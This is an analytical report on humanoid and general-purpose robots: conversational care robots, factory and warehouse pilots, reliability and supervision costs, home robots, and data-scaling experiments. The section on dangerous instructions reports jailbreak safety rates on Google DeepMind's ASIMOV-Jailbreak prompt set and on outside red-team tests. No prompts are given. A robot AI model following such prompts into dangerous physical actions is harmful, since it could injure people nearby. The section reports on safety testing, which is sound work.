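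The Dutch hospital used Furhat, a robotic head with an animated face projected onto a mask. It followed the patient with its eyes and copied the emotion that its camera software detected. Copying is a crude way to show sympathy, because the emotions it could copy included anger and disgust, which a patient in pain may not want to see in response. The researchers didn't test the expressions separately from the conversation.

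Gestures can also be part of a physical task. Figure's package-sorting robot hands a package to a person who holds out a hand, but it had been trained on demonstrations of that handover. A robot that helps in a kitchen would have to distinguish a hand held out to take a plate from one held out to mean "wait".

The most important signal from a robot with heavy arms may be a warning of what it is about to do. Some systems could give one with little extra work. π0.5, for example, already generates its next step as text, so a speech program could read "open the drawer" aloud before the arm moved. A bystander would then know which job comes next, but not where the robot's elbow will go.

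### Patients and older people

In the hospital study, 21 people with osteoarthritis, aged 43 to 77, and seven health workers talked with Furhat about the disease and its treatment. Some of the patients had no experience with technology. Patients gave the robot an average rating of 2.13 and staff gave it 1.89, on a scale where zero is neutral and anything above 1.5 counts as positive. The staff's lowest rating, 0.8, was for how exciting the robot was to use.

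The researchers had made the job easier than open conversation. The robot drew its answers from websites that the rheumatology department had approved, and a list of topics guided the patients' questions, which is a sensible way to reduce false medical advice. However, the study had no control group, and its questionnaire measured how people felt about using the robot. To learn whether the robot improved care, the hospital would need to test what patients remembered or did afterwards, and compare the results with those of patients who received a leaflet or talked to a nurse.

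More research concerns older people. A 2025 systematic review in the journal *Geriatric Nursing* examined 41 studies of robots for emotional support, communication and physical assistance, and health management. According to Market Business News, the review found benefits for depression and quality of life, along with concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered different types of care robot, so a benefit found with one type can't be assumed for another. For example, evidence that a companion robot cheers up a care-home resident doesn't show that a humanoid can safely help that resident out of bed.

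A friendly manner also does little to preserve people's trust after a robot makes a serious mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services* describes a study in which older adults liked a robot that behaved warmly and used touch, but their trust fell significantly when it made an error with medication, however sociable it had been. Trust was associated with willingness to have the robot at home.

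### What a physical body adds

A robot that only talks has to compete with a phone or a smart speaker, which costs less and doesn't have to keep its balance. To find out whether the body is worth having, researchers need to compare the robot with the same software used on a screen or through voice alone.

Kian and colleagues compared a robot with a chatbot and worksheets for cognitive behavioural therapy exercises, which teach people to question unhelpful thoughts. Over 15 days, 38 university students did the exercises. Some used Blossom, a small robot with a crocheted cover that costs about $450, including its computer. Others used either a text chatbot with the same language model or ordinary worksheets.

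Psychological distress fell significantly among students who used the robot or the worksheets, but not among those who used the chatbot. Anxiety fell significantly within a session on more days with the robot than with the other two methods combined. These results favour the robot, but each group had only about 13 students, and a significant fall in one group but not another doesn't establish a significant difference between them. The worksheet result also shows that students could benefit without talking to a machine. Blossom read its replies aloud while the chatbot didn't, so the voice may have mattered more than the body.

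Other studies separate some of these influences. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a voice alone with a voice accompanied by an animated person on a screen. Participants trusted the voice alone slightly more (7.5 against 7.05 out of ten) and rated it more effective (8.15 against 7.2). Individual ratings varied by more than these gaps, but adding a visible figure did not automatically improve ratings.

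A robot in the same room may have a stronger effect on people than a figure on a screen. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites an experiment in which learners gained more from a physical robot tutor than from a voice or an on-screen character that gave the same kind of personalised lessons. In another, people rated a robot and their interactions with it more positively when it was physically present. van 't Klooster and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted health instructions more from a robot than from a tablet.

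People who like a robot more don't necessarily follow its advice more. *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, a review of trust among health workers, describes a test in which 17 doctors and nurses received advice from either a robot or a computer. They had a better attitude towards the robot, but they trusted the two about equally and their error rates didn't differ. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect on decisions.

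A robot's body may matter more for helping people persist. *Examining the Potential of Social Robots to Increase Adherence in Internet-based CBT* reports that people stuck to an online therapy programme better, and were more satisfied with it, when a social robot accompanied it. Their loneliness and mental state did not improve significantly. The programme had only three sessions, and the people with the robot had fewer mood problems at the start, which left little room for improvement.

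A robot's influence could grow if people keep returning to it. *Responsible Personalisation* describes a longer study in which participants trusted a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones, and warns that a body can magnify both the harms and the benefits of personalisation. Growing trust doesn't prove that the robot persuades people, though. A direct test would give people the same doubtful advice from a robot and from a speaker over several weeks, and count how often they followed it.

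### Dangerous instructions and people nearby

A robot that follows spoken requests must also refuse some of them. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak is a set of 1,500 prompts designed to induce dangerous actions. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, reports safety rates on it of 98.8% for Gemini 4 Argon and 73.5% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) gives 99.5% and 82%, and says that these figures come from the company and that nobody outside it has verified them.

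Either pair of figures is a large improvement on one company's own test. In similar tests by RoboCurve, which is outside the company, robots exceeded its limit for acceptable risk 27% of the time, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. This rate doesn't contradict Google DeepMind's, because the systems and prompts were different.

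A robot can also hurt someone while carrying out a harmless request. Gemini Robotics 2.5 checks its reasoning for hazards as it moves, and Infobae reports that safe task completion rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. As with the model's other reported gains, Infobae doesn't give the actual rates, which a buyer would need to judge whether the robot is safe enough to work beside staff.

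### Conversation during physical work

Robots can now give directions, answer questions from approved material and keep up a short conversation with one person, usually replying within a second or two. They are less dependable in group conversations. None of these jobs requires hands, but fetching the jar a customer points at, taking a plate from someone or helping to carry a table requires the robot to handle objects while communicating.

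Errors at each step compound. Suppose a robot hears a request correctly 95% of the time, identifies the right object 90% of the time, and picks it off a shelf 76.3% of the time, as Google DeepMind's Apollo 2 did in July. It will succeed with about 65% of requests, or fewer if some handovers fail. Asking a good clarifying question could prevent some of the hearing and identification errors, but not the failed grasps.

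Timing also affects safety. The mall robot in Inoue and colleagues' study switched off its microphone while it was speaking, so visitors couldn't interrupt it. That is a small nuisance when a robot is giving directions, but a robot pouring hot water has to hear "stop" even while it is speaking. One way to do this is to remove the sound of the robot's own loudspeaker from the recording, as Teleco's software does.

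The command must then take effect quickly. A hand moving at half a metre per second would travel nearly 60 centimetres in the 1.15 seconds that the faster mall robot took to reply. UA.News notes that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to its commands. A word such as "stop" therefore needs its own route to the controller that bypasses any language model, and people nearby also need a physical stop button.

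Companies are announcing robots for jobs that could combine the two kinds of work. In November 2026 the Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) presented IRON, a humanoid with 76 degrees of freedom and more than 1,500 touch-sensing points. XPENG says IRON can recognise people, keep track of a conversation and adjust its grip by touch, and that its safeguards include collision detection and an emergency stop. The company plans to start training IRON as an assistant in its shops in the first quarter of 2027, where the robot will greet customers and guide them through the products.

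The announcement describes a plan and a list of features but gives no results from customers. The two duties it names are mostly talking, and a 30-centimetre robot with no useful hands has already given directions in a mall. To show that IRON can do more than that smaller robot, XPENG would need to report how often IRON understood a customer, fetched the right item and handed it over without help from staff.

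## Records from factories, warehouses and homes

XPENG has yet to put IRON to work in its shops, but a few other robots have already worked in factories and warehouses for months. In that time, parts wear out, batteries run down, networks fail, and somebody has to restart the robot when it stops. A full record would show how much each problem disrupts the work. However, the published records come from companies that sell the robots or run the plants, and these companies tend to report total hours and items moved without saying how often a person had to help.

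### Figure 02 on a BMW welding line

Figure's earlier humanoid, Figure 02, worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. In each cycle it took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. Ordinary six-axis robots then welded the parts and fed them into the main line. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, which is consistent with three parts for each of 30,000 cars. The robot took about 1.2 million steps, or 40 per car.

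That works out at 72 parts an hour, or one cycle every 150 seconds. The job required a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading, which is nearly 129 parts an hour. The robot averaged 56% of that rate. The totals don't show whether it loaded each set of parts quickly enough and then waited for the next car, or lost time to faults.

Figure's two other targets were that the robot had to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift, which requires a success rate of about 99.7% for each part, and finish each shift without anyone pausing or resetting it. At 24 cycles an hour, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles, so a robot that only just met the first target would still make a mistake in two or three of them. It would have to correct those mistakes itself to meet the second target. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant*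 (2025) notes that Figure didn't share results for any of its targets.

The period of regular work was shorter than the reported deployment. BMW Group describes ten months of ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, and Figure describes an 11-month deployment. But 1,250 hours is only 125 such shifts, or 25 weeks, which is consistent with the six months of daily running that Figure also mentions.

Fortune (2025) helps to explain the difference. In February 2025, Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that a "fleet of robots" was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. But Steve Wilson, a BMW spokesman, told the magazine that until some time in March the robot had only practised outside production hours. He also said that one robot worked at a time, on one task. Assembly Magazine reported that the whole pilot used two robots.

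The forearm failed most often. It has to fit three joints' worth of movement into a small, hot space, and in Figure 02 it also held a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed that board and the moving cables from its next robot, Figure 03. The company calls hardware failures "minimal" but doesn't give a number. A robot working one ten-hour shift a day, five days a week, would run for 2,500 hours in 50 weeks, so the whole record covers half a year of single-shift use, which is too short to reveal a bearing that wears out after two years.

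Figure 03 has since gone to the same plant for a harder job called sequencing, which involves picking parts for the assembly line and putting each in the correct slot. The parts may have shifted or turned in their containers, and the robot also has to pull a heavy cart. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* calls this a first demonstration and gives no hours or output. BMW also calls it a demonstration, and in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka says development is continuing at the plant and at Figure.

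### Apollo at Mercedes-Benz and the cost of a failure

Mercedes-Benz has a success rate to report, but less information about how long the robot worked. The humanoid was Apollo 2, made by Apptronik and controlled by Gemini Robotics 2.5. It worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, in what Google DeepMind calls a pilot. The task was kitting. According to Infobae, the robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, and it corrected gaps in the trays on its own. It succeeded 96% of the time. (UA.News writes that the robots assembled components, but putting brackets in trays comes before assembly.)

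Assembly Magazine's *Mercedes-Benz Deploys Humanoids at Berlin Assembly Plant* describes an earlier trial at a different Mercedes-Benz factory, in Marienfelde, where an Apollo robot moved materials. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, says the models used in the newer trial improved greatly in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory.

The news reports don't make clear what counted as one success in the 96% figure. If each bracket was counted separately, a robot filling a tray with ten brackets would get the whole tray right only 66% of the time. If a success meant a whole tray of ten, the robot must have handled about 99.6% of the brackets correctly.

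A success rate is also less certain when it comes from fewer attempts. With 96 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 90% to 98%. A robot making one attempt a minute would fail about once every ten minutes at 90%, and about once an hour at 98%.

For a factory manager, the time between failures is more useful than the success rate:

average time between failures = time per cycle / (1 − success rate)

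The table below assumes one cycle a minute. It also assumes, for illustration, that a worker who costs $30 an hour needs three minutes to deal with each failure.

| Success rate | Average time between failures | Failures per eight-hour shift | Worker's time per robot-hour | Cost per robot-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 25 minutes | 19 | 7 minutes | $3.60 |
| 98% | 50 minutes | 10 | 4 minutes | $1.80 |
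| 99% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 | 2 minutes | $0.90 |
| 99.9% | 16 hours 40 minutes | One every two shifts | 11 seconds | $0.09 |
| 99.99% | 167 hours | One every 21 shifts | 1 second | $0.01 |

The low cost at 96% assumes that the worker has something useful to do between failures. If the worker has to stand beside a single robot in case it stops, the robot hasn't replaced anyone and the plant still pays the full $30 an hour.

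Sharing one worker among several robots spreads that cost, but then robots have to wait for help. In a standard queueing model with random failures and varying repair times, a worker looking after eight robots that each succeed 96% of the time would be busy about 75% of the time, and nearly two of the robots would be standing still at any moment. If each robot succeeded 99.9% of the time, the worker would be busy only about 2% of the time and could look after a much larger group, perhaps alongside another job.

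A stoppage can also cost more than the worker's wages. On a line that needs a set of parts every 84 seconds, a three-minute stop delays two cars unless the plant keeps a stock of finished sets. Stops do less harm in kitting because the robot can fill trays in advance, but a wrong bracket may go unnoticed until someone tries to fit it to a car. If the robot can't detect which 4% of its work is wrong, a person has to check all of it.

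Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind expects the last 4% to be hard to close, according to UA.News. Raising the success rate from 96% to 99.9% means preventing 39 of every 40 failures. The remaining failures also take longer to collect. At one cycle a minute, a robot with a 96% success rate produces 100 failures in about 42 hours. At 99.9%, that takes about 1,700 hours, which is longer than Figure 02's entire record at BMW.

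A robot would have to complete about 3,000 cycles without a failure before a tester could be 95% confident that it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. At one cycle a minute, that would take 50 hours of continuous work, and testing it on a new type of part could take another 50.

### Digit's 65,000 hours

Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has the longest record. The company reports more than 65,000 hours of commercial work over nearly three years. Its customers include the logistics company GXO, the parts maker Schaeffler, Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company. The current version, Digit 4, mostly moves totes, which are reusable bins for carrying goods in warehouses. A tote has a known size and shape whatever is inside it, so Digit doesn't have to work out how to hold each new product.

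At a GXO warehouse near Atlanta, Digit moved more than 100,000 totes with about 98% accuracy "while on-task". If that rate held throughout, it mishandled about 2,000 totes. At one tote a minute, it would make a mistake about every 50 minutes, or about ten times in an eight-hour shift.

The 98% accuracy applies only "while on-task", which excludes time when a robot is charging, waiting for an engineer or switched off. A robot that worked only half the day could therefore have the same accuracy as one that worked all day. Agility's fleet software gives customers the robots' uptime, throughput and average time between incidents. Those numbers would show how much work Digit does for each hour of human help, but the company's announcement includes only the accuracy.

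Dividing the 100,000 totes by the 65,000 hours also doesn't give a valid rate, because the hours cover every site and the totes cover only one. Agility had investors in mind when it published these figures, since it was preparing to merge with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a listed company set up to acquire a business.

Agility has announced a successor, Digit 5, with changes it says customers asked for. The Digit 4 payload and both hours-per-day figures are calculated from the company's numbers.

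| | Digit 4 | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Load it can lift repeatedly | About 16 kg | 22.7 kg |
| Working time for each hour of charging | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Longest possible working day | 16 hours | Nearly 22 hours |
| Highest reach | 1.7 metres | 2.2 metres |
| Main work | Moving totes | Totes, with loading pallets, tending machines, kitting and inspection planned |
| Availability | At work with customers | Early access in the first half of 2027, general sale by the end of 2027 |

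Digit 5's battery may matter more than its payload. The robot runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine. Even if it worked no faster than the older robots, a warehouse would need only 11 to keep ten workstations going around the clock, instead of 15. A third of the older robots would be charging at any time.

Battery life limits other humanoids too. During Figure's package-sorting livestream, a viewer saw the company replace the working robot about once an hour. Digit 5's battery numbers are specifications, and it would take months of charging ten or more times a day to learn how the battery ages.

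Digit 5's heavier payload means it could do more jobs. Agility says 50 pounds, or 22.7 kilograms, covers all the lifting one person does in workplaces under the rules of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Digit 5 will also have interchangeable grippers, so a warehouse could fit one tool for totes and another for tending a machine. Each new job would still need its own training and performance record, and the 98% figure for totes gives little idea of how well Digit will pick small parts for kitting.

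### Working without a fence

Most industrial robots work behind barriers. BMW added barriers and partitions for its humanoid pilot, according to Market Business News, and the robot, Figure 02, put parts on a fixture inside an enclosed cell. Barriers help keep people away from moving arms, but they take up floor space and stop the robot from sharing an aisle or workbench with people. If a plant has to fence off an area for each humanoid, the human shape loses much of its advantage, since an ordinary arm could often do the same job in the same area.

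The safety fence between robots and people is harder to remove when the robots have legs. Cutting the power usually makes an arm bolted to the floor safe, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance and can fall without it. Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, and if it toppled it could hit anyone standing within about two metres.

Agility designed Digit 5 to detect people with several types of sensor and respond by moving away, stopping or sitting down. Sitting presumably means the robot no longer has to balance. A separate safety controller supervises these responses, so they don't depend on the program that moves the totes. The robot also uses lights and sounds to warn people of its next movement.

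Digit has to start responding before a person gets too close. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers three metres in two seconds, so if Digit needed two seconds to notice someone and sit down, it would have to start while the person was still more than three metres away. In a busy aisle, people could interrupt its work often. Twenty interruptions an hour, at 15 seconds each, would take up five minutes of every working hour, nearly as much as the time lost at a 96% success rate in the supervision example.

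A robot also has to detect people far more reliably than it does its work. If it meets people 20 times an hour and its sensors miss one person in a thousand, it would miss someone about every 50 hours. That 99.9% success rate would be excellent for moving totes but unacceptable for avoiding collisions with a 129-kilogram machine. This is a good reason to keep the safety controller separate and to use more than one kind of sensor.

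Safety rules written for fixed arms don't fully address machines that can fall over. The International Organization for Standardization is developing ISO 25785-1, which Agility describes as the first international safety standard for humanoids. In the United States and Canada, a technical report called R15.108 will cover robots that have to keep moving to stay upright. Agility is helping to write both. Manufacturers commonly help write industrial standards because they know the machines best, but this means Agility is helping to set rules for its own product.

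Until the standard is ready, manufacturers and customers have to build much of the safety case separately for each site. Agility says Digit was the first humanoid to pass an independent field evaluation on a customer's production line, against safety standards that OSHA administers. That is stronger evidence than a promise that Digit 5 will work near people, but it applies to a particular robot doing a particular job. Digit 5 will have a new body and share space with people in a new way. Agility expects Digit 5 to carry a CE mark, which it would need for sale in the European Union.

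### Workplaces that suit robots

BMW chose the body shop in Spartanburg because it was already highly automated. Staff had experience with new machines, and automated transport robots delivered almost all of the material. Figure 02 therefore received the same types of part at the same station all day. BMW involved its IT, safety, production and logistics departments early and connected the robot to its existing automation through standard interfaces. Market Business News reports that BMW also improved the plant's 5G coverage.

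The company says moving from the laboratory to production took less time than it expected. That is encouraging for other car plants, which have similar stations and staff. It is weaker evidence about small workshops, where nobody delivers parts in racks and the owner can't spare an engineer for months.

BMW's next pilot, in Leipzig, will use AEON, a robot from the sensor and software company Hexagon. AEON has a human-like upper body but travels on wheels, which makes balance less of a problem, and BMW can attach different hands, grippers or scanning tools. BMW plans to use it in battery assembly and in making components, so the pilot should show whether one robot can be useful in more than one job.

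Careful manufacturers introduce these machines slowly, as BMW's schedule shows. BMW first assesses a robot on paper and then tests it in a laboratory on tasks from its own factories. AEON passed those stages and had a short trial in the plant in December 2025. BMW planned another trial from April 2026 and the pilot from that summer. Regular testing would therefore start at least six months after the robot's first day in the factory, and BMW would decide on wider use only after that.

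### Laundry, packing and a wheel loader

Car makers have the staff to run pilots like these. Smaller companies are experimenting with building or buying a robot and renting the model that controls it. Physical Intelligence opened a trial version of a rental service in October 2026. Customers upload training demonstrations, fine-tune a model on Physical Intelligence's computers and then connect their own robots to that model. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) lists more than a dozen companies that have used the firm's models.

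Nakamura (2026) reports that one of them, Weave Robotics, uses the models in robots that fold clothes for a laundry in San Francisco, and that another, Ultra, packs warehouse orders. A third, Actor, runs a wheel loader in Utah that has nobody in its cab and scoops material into a dump truck. Physical Intelligence describes this as a real commercial deployment.

This variety is good evidence that one family of models can be a useful starting point for very different machines. It doesn't show that a customer can switch a robot from folding to packing just by asking, because each company fine-tunes its model for its own job and the resulting robot is still quite specialised.

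The failures Physical Intelligence mentions are also specific to each job. A shirt arrives inside out, an ingredient won't stay in a scoop, or a part lands in the wrong position. Developers record demonstrations of the difficult case, retrain the model, test it on the robot and look for the next problem. Nakamura points out that this process rewards companies that know the work well, because they can recognise which failures matter. A laundry, for example, would know how often clothes arrive inside out and whether customers mind a crooked fold.

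Setting up a robot for a new job can be quick at first. After four days of work with the service, a company called Almond had its two-armed robot smoothing the edges of spacers, which are parts of the robot itself. A small manufacturer could manage a four-day setup, even if the robot still fails often afterward. Making the robot as reliable as a normal production machine is a separate task, for the reasons shown in the 99.9% example.

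Most of these robots receive their movements from computers in a data centre, and some customers had trouble with their network connections. If the hosted models send movements in chunks about as long as π0.7's, the robot has roughly half a second of movement in reserve. If the connection drops for longer than that, the robot has to stop. Stopping is a minor nuisance when the robot is folding a towel, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil needs a safe way to wait. A company can avoid the problem by running a smaller model on the robot, though smaller models are usually less capable.

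Remote staff also step in when a robot gets stuck, as in Physical Intelligence's order-packing deployments. This can be a sensible way to run a robot that succeeds 96% of the time, because one person can clear faults for several customers without being in the building. But remote staff can't retrieve a box that has fallen on the floor out of the robot's reach, and they depend on the same network connection.

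Physical Intelligence hasn't yet earned any revenue from commercial use, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026). Weave and Ultra may still earn money from their robots, since their customers pay them directly. A rival, Skild AI, said in September that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million. Revenue is useful evidence because it shows that customers are willing to pay, but some may be paying for experiments.

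### NEO and help from a remote operator

Home robots have much less of a track record. 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, at $20,000 for early buyers or $499 a month. According to its order page, US deliveries start in 2026. The company plans to start subscription deliveries later and to sell in other countries from 2027. Market Business News warns that these plans are not evidence that many households have the robot.

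NEO will arrive with what 1X calls basic autonomy. For an unfamiliar or complicated chore, the owner can schedule a session in which an expert supervises the robot remotely. The most useful number for a buyer would be the share of NEO's working time that involves such help. If that share were 60% rather than 5%, the owner would be relying on a remote worker for most of the robot's working time.

The difference also determines whether the business can make money. Suppose NEO works for two hours a day and a remote expert controls it for a fifth of that time, or 24 minutes. That is 12 hours of labour a month, which at $20 an hour would cost $240, nearly half of the subscription, before 1X had paid for the robot, its repairs or its computing. The company can schedule sessions one after another, so an expert could serve up to 20 such homes in an eight-hour shift, far more than if everyone asked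 for help after dinner.

A home robot has fewer jobs to do each day than a factory robot, so the same success rate means fewer failures. A robot that does five chores a day would fail about every five days at a 96% success rate, and about every 200 days at 99.9%. But household chores take longer than factory jobs, and each involves many separate movements. Figure's Helix 2.5 has a 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes, far below either rate.

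The owner has to deal with those failures, and may have bought the robot to avoid the work. An untrained owner may also find it harder than a factory worker would to tell whether a stopped robot is safe to approach. Children and pets can't follow a site's safety rules, and people won't fence off a robot in their kitchen. Remote help also raises a privacy problem that factories rarely have, because the operator has to see inside the home. Market Business News advises buyers to find out when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings.

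### Robots at work

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counted five million industrial robots at work worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, according to Market Business News. Most of these are not general-purpose robots. The count covers every type of industrial robot, including the scripted arms that welded the parts Figure 02 handled at BMW.

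Warehouses also use newer machines that can handle varied goods. Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch were among the reasons why Epoch AI's survey gave warehouse picking its highest grade. Neither has a human shape, and each does a narrower range of work than its maker would expect of a humanoid. A robot doesn't have to be general to cope with some variety, and a company that only needs to move stock has little reason to buy one with legs.

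Working hours are a better measure of paid work than the number of humanoids shipped, because buyers also include laboratories, developers and firms that want a robot for exhibitions. Digit's 65,000 hours over nearly three years equal the working time of about 11 full-time employees, at 2,000 hours a year each. More than 11 Digits were probably at work by the end, since a growing fleet accumulates most of its hours late. Figure 02's hours at BMW come to less than two thirds of one full-time year. If half of the world's industrial robots were running at once, they would match Digit's 65,000 hours in about a minute and a half.

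Orders suggest that the number of humanoids will grow, though from a very low base. By May 2026, Agility had more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, spread over several years and conditional on it meeting milestones. That would buy about 2,300 robots at $130,000 each, the price Epoch AI's survey lists for Figure's humanoid. The true number could be quite different, because Digit's price may differ and such orders often include software and maintenance. Even 2,300 would be less than 0.4% of the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025 alone.

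## Data experiments and forecasts for the next few years

Agility's customers have ordered robots that are supposed to do more jobs than today's can. Most developers expect to make robots this capable by training them on far more data, and by late 2026 several had measured how much the extra data helps.

### Learning from recordings of people

An hour of teleoperation requires a robot and a skilled operator, so developers would rather record people doing the work by hand. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, tested whether Physical Intelligence's π0.5 could learn from such recordings. People wore cameras on their heads and both wrists, and recorded a total of three to five hours of each job. Software reconstructed the 3D positions of their hands, and the model learned to predict the hand movements as if the person were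 another type of robot.

Each job included something missing from the robot's own recordings. Robots had packed eggs into cartons, for example, but only people had sorted them by colour. With the recordings of people, the robot's sorting accuracy rose from 57% to 78%. Its success rate rose from 32% to 71% at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen, and from 25% to 50% at tidying the top of a dresser.

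The benefit depended on how varied the model's earlier robot training was. The researchers repeated the experiment with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their data for the robots they were testing. The human recordings didn't help at 0% or 25% but clearly helped at 75% and above, and data from other types of robot increased the gain. The model's internal representations of people and robots also overlapped more as the robot training became more varied, which may be why human movements started to transfer to robots.

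The human recordings extended skills that the robots already had. They didn't indicate when to open or close the gripper, because the researchers couldn't estimate that reliably from a human hand. They also showed the same kitchen or sorting rule that the test used, so the training data already covered the test tasks, even though the robot hadn't done them before.

NVIDIA has used human video on a much larger scale. GR00T 2 learned from 402,730 hours of video from cameras worn by people at work, 10,184 hours of recordings with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation, so people's own hands appear in more than 90% of the total. In the 72-task test described earlier, adding all the human video raised the result from 50% to 70% on the real robot and from 64% to 77% in a video simulation. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* describes both results as success rates, but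 Huxiu's *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the real-robot figure as task progress. If Huxiu is right, the robot completed at most 70% of its attempts, and probably fewer.

Huxiu also reports success rates for single skills transferred from people to robots. One robot lined a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetted it in 65% of trials after learning the job only from human demonstrations. A YAM arm built a toy truck in 60% of trials after learning from people using a hand-held gripper. Both robots still needed some general movement data of their own, which fits what Kareer and colleagues found.

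The kind of recording can matter more than the amount. LiberAI reports that 10,000 hours of recordings from people wearing sensor gloves helped its robot model more than two million hours of web video. Gloves record how the fingers move, while the model has to infer this from web video, often from a poor angle. A smaller experiment in *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) isolates this effect. Two models trained on the same 1,000 hours of video, but one also learned to predict the people's hand movements in about half of it. That model had a success rate of 75.2%, compared with 70.4% for the other.

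### What the scaling curves measure

A scaling curve shows how some measure of performance changes with the amount of training data. Developers of language models have used such curves to predict the benefit of a larger training run before paying for it, and robot developers would like to do the same. The start-up Generalist published one in November 2025, in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It has the form

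L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data and L is the model's error in predicting the next movement in recordings kept out of its training. D_c and α are constants chosen to fit the results. If α were 0.1, for illustration, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data.

A smaller prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish more tasks. Generalist therefore also ran blind trials on real robots, and found that models with more pretraining succeeded more often after fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of data from the tasks. The highest success rates, up to 99%, came after more than 550 hours of such data. On a long task that the company had left out of training, it reports only that the prediction error fell. A model with a billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with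 six or seven billion kept improving.

Generalist's next model, GEN-1, came out in April 2026. It was pretrained on more than 500,000 hours of recordings made by people wearing cheap devices, with no robot data until fine-tuning. After about an hour of robot data per task, its success rate averaged 99% on servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same three tasks, and a model without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 also folded more than 200 boxes in a row. A robot with a 98.5% success rate per box would do that less than one time in 20.

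This seems to contradict the finding by Kareer and colleagues that their model needed varied robot data before human recordings became useful. The recording devices may explain the difference. Generalist sent thousands of robot hands to its data collection sites, and recordings of a person working with a robot's hand are much closer to a robot's recordings than those from a head camera. The company also changed its training methods and added reinforcement learning between the two models, so the improvement can't be attributed to data alone. Some of the tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

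*EgoScale* (2026) used up to about 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras and measured the error in predicting people's hand movements. The error fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours. On a real robot with a 22-joint hand, task completion rose from 0.30 after 1,000 hours to 0.71 after 20,000, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). NVIDIA, which used the data for a later model, calls the result the first scaling law for dexterity.

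*EgoScale* reports no evidence of diminishing returns, which is true for each doubling of the data but not for each added hour. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours lowered the error about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Task completion also can't keep rising at the same rate. It rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points per doubling, and at that rate GR00T 2's 402,730 hours of data would have produced a score of 112%.

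A more tightly controlled experiment found a much smaller effect. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data and the amount of training fixed, and increased the human data from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. After training on a set of simulated kitchen tasks, a VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8% and a world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 trials, and chance alone would produce a gap as wide as either of these about one time in five, so the extra human data may not have helped on these tasks.

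Yuan and colleagues also measured wrist and finger predictions separately. More human data made the models better at predicting where the wrist should go, with errors on a real robot's recordings falling by about a fifth, but it did not consistently improve their predictions for the fingers. That would be a serious limit, since the fingers do the difficult part of many jobs. The result may be partly due to the models predicting fingertip positions. *EgoScale* instead converted human movements into joint angles for the robot's hand, and found that this worked better than using fingertips. *EgoScale* also used over ten times as much video, and about 50 hours of human recordings made with a camera arrangement that matched the robot's.

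| Experiment | Data | What was measured | Does it cover unseen tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-0 | Up to 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings | Error in predicting the next movement; success after fine-tuning | Prediction error only |
| *EgoScale* | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video | Error in predicting people's hands; task completion on a robot | No, the robot trained on the tasks |
| *Motus2* (2026) | 2,000 to 20,000 hours of human video from paired cameras | Error in predicting people's movements | New recordings, but no robot tasks |
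| *EgoStudy* | About 18 to 1,850 hours of human video | Error in predicting a robot's movements; success in simulation | No, the models trained on the tasks |
| GR00T 2 | None to all of 402,730 hours of human video | Results on 72 real-robot tasks | A fixed list of tasks |

None of these curves shows how the success rate on unfamiliar tasks changes with the amount of data, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. There are signs that such a curve would start low. The model in *Ego4WAM* (2026) learned from about 15,000 hours of human video, and its two scores on RoboDojo's varied tasks were 15.04 and 10.78%. Those scores include a gain of only about a point each from adding hand-movement data to the video.

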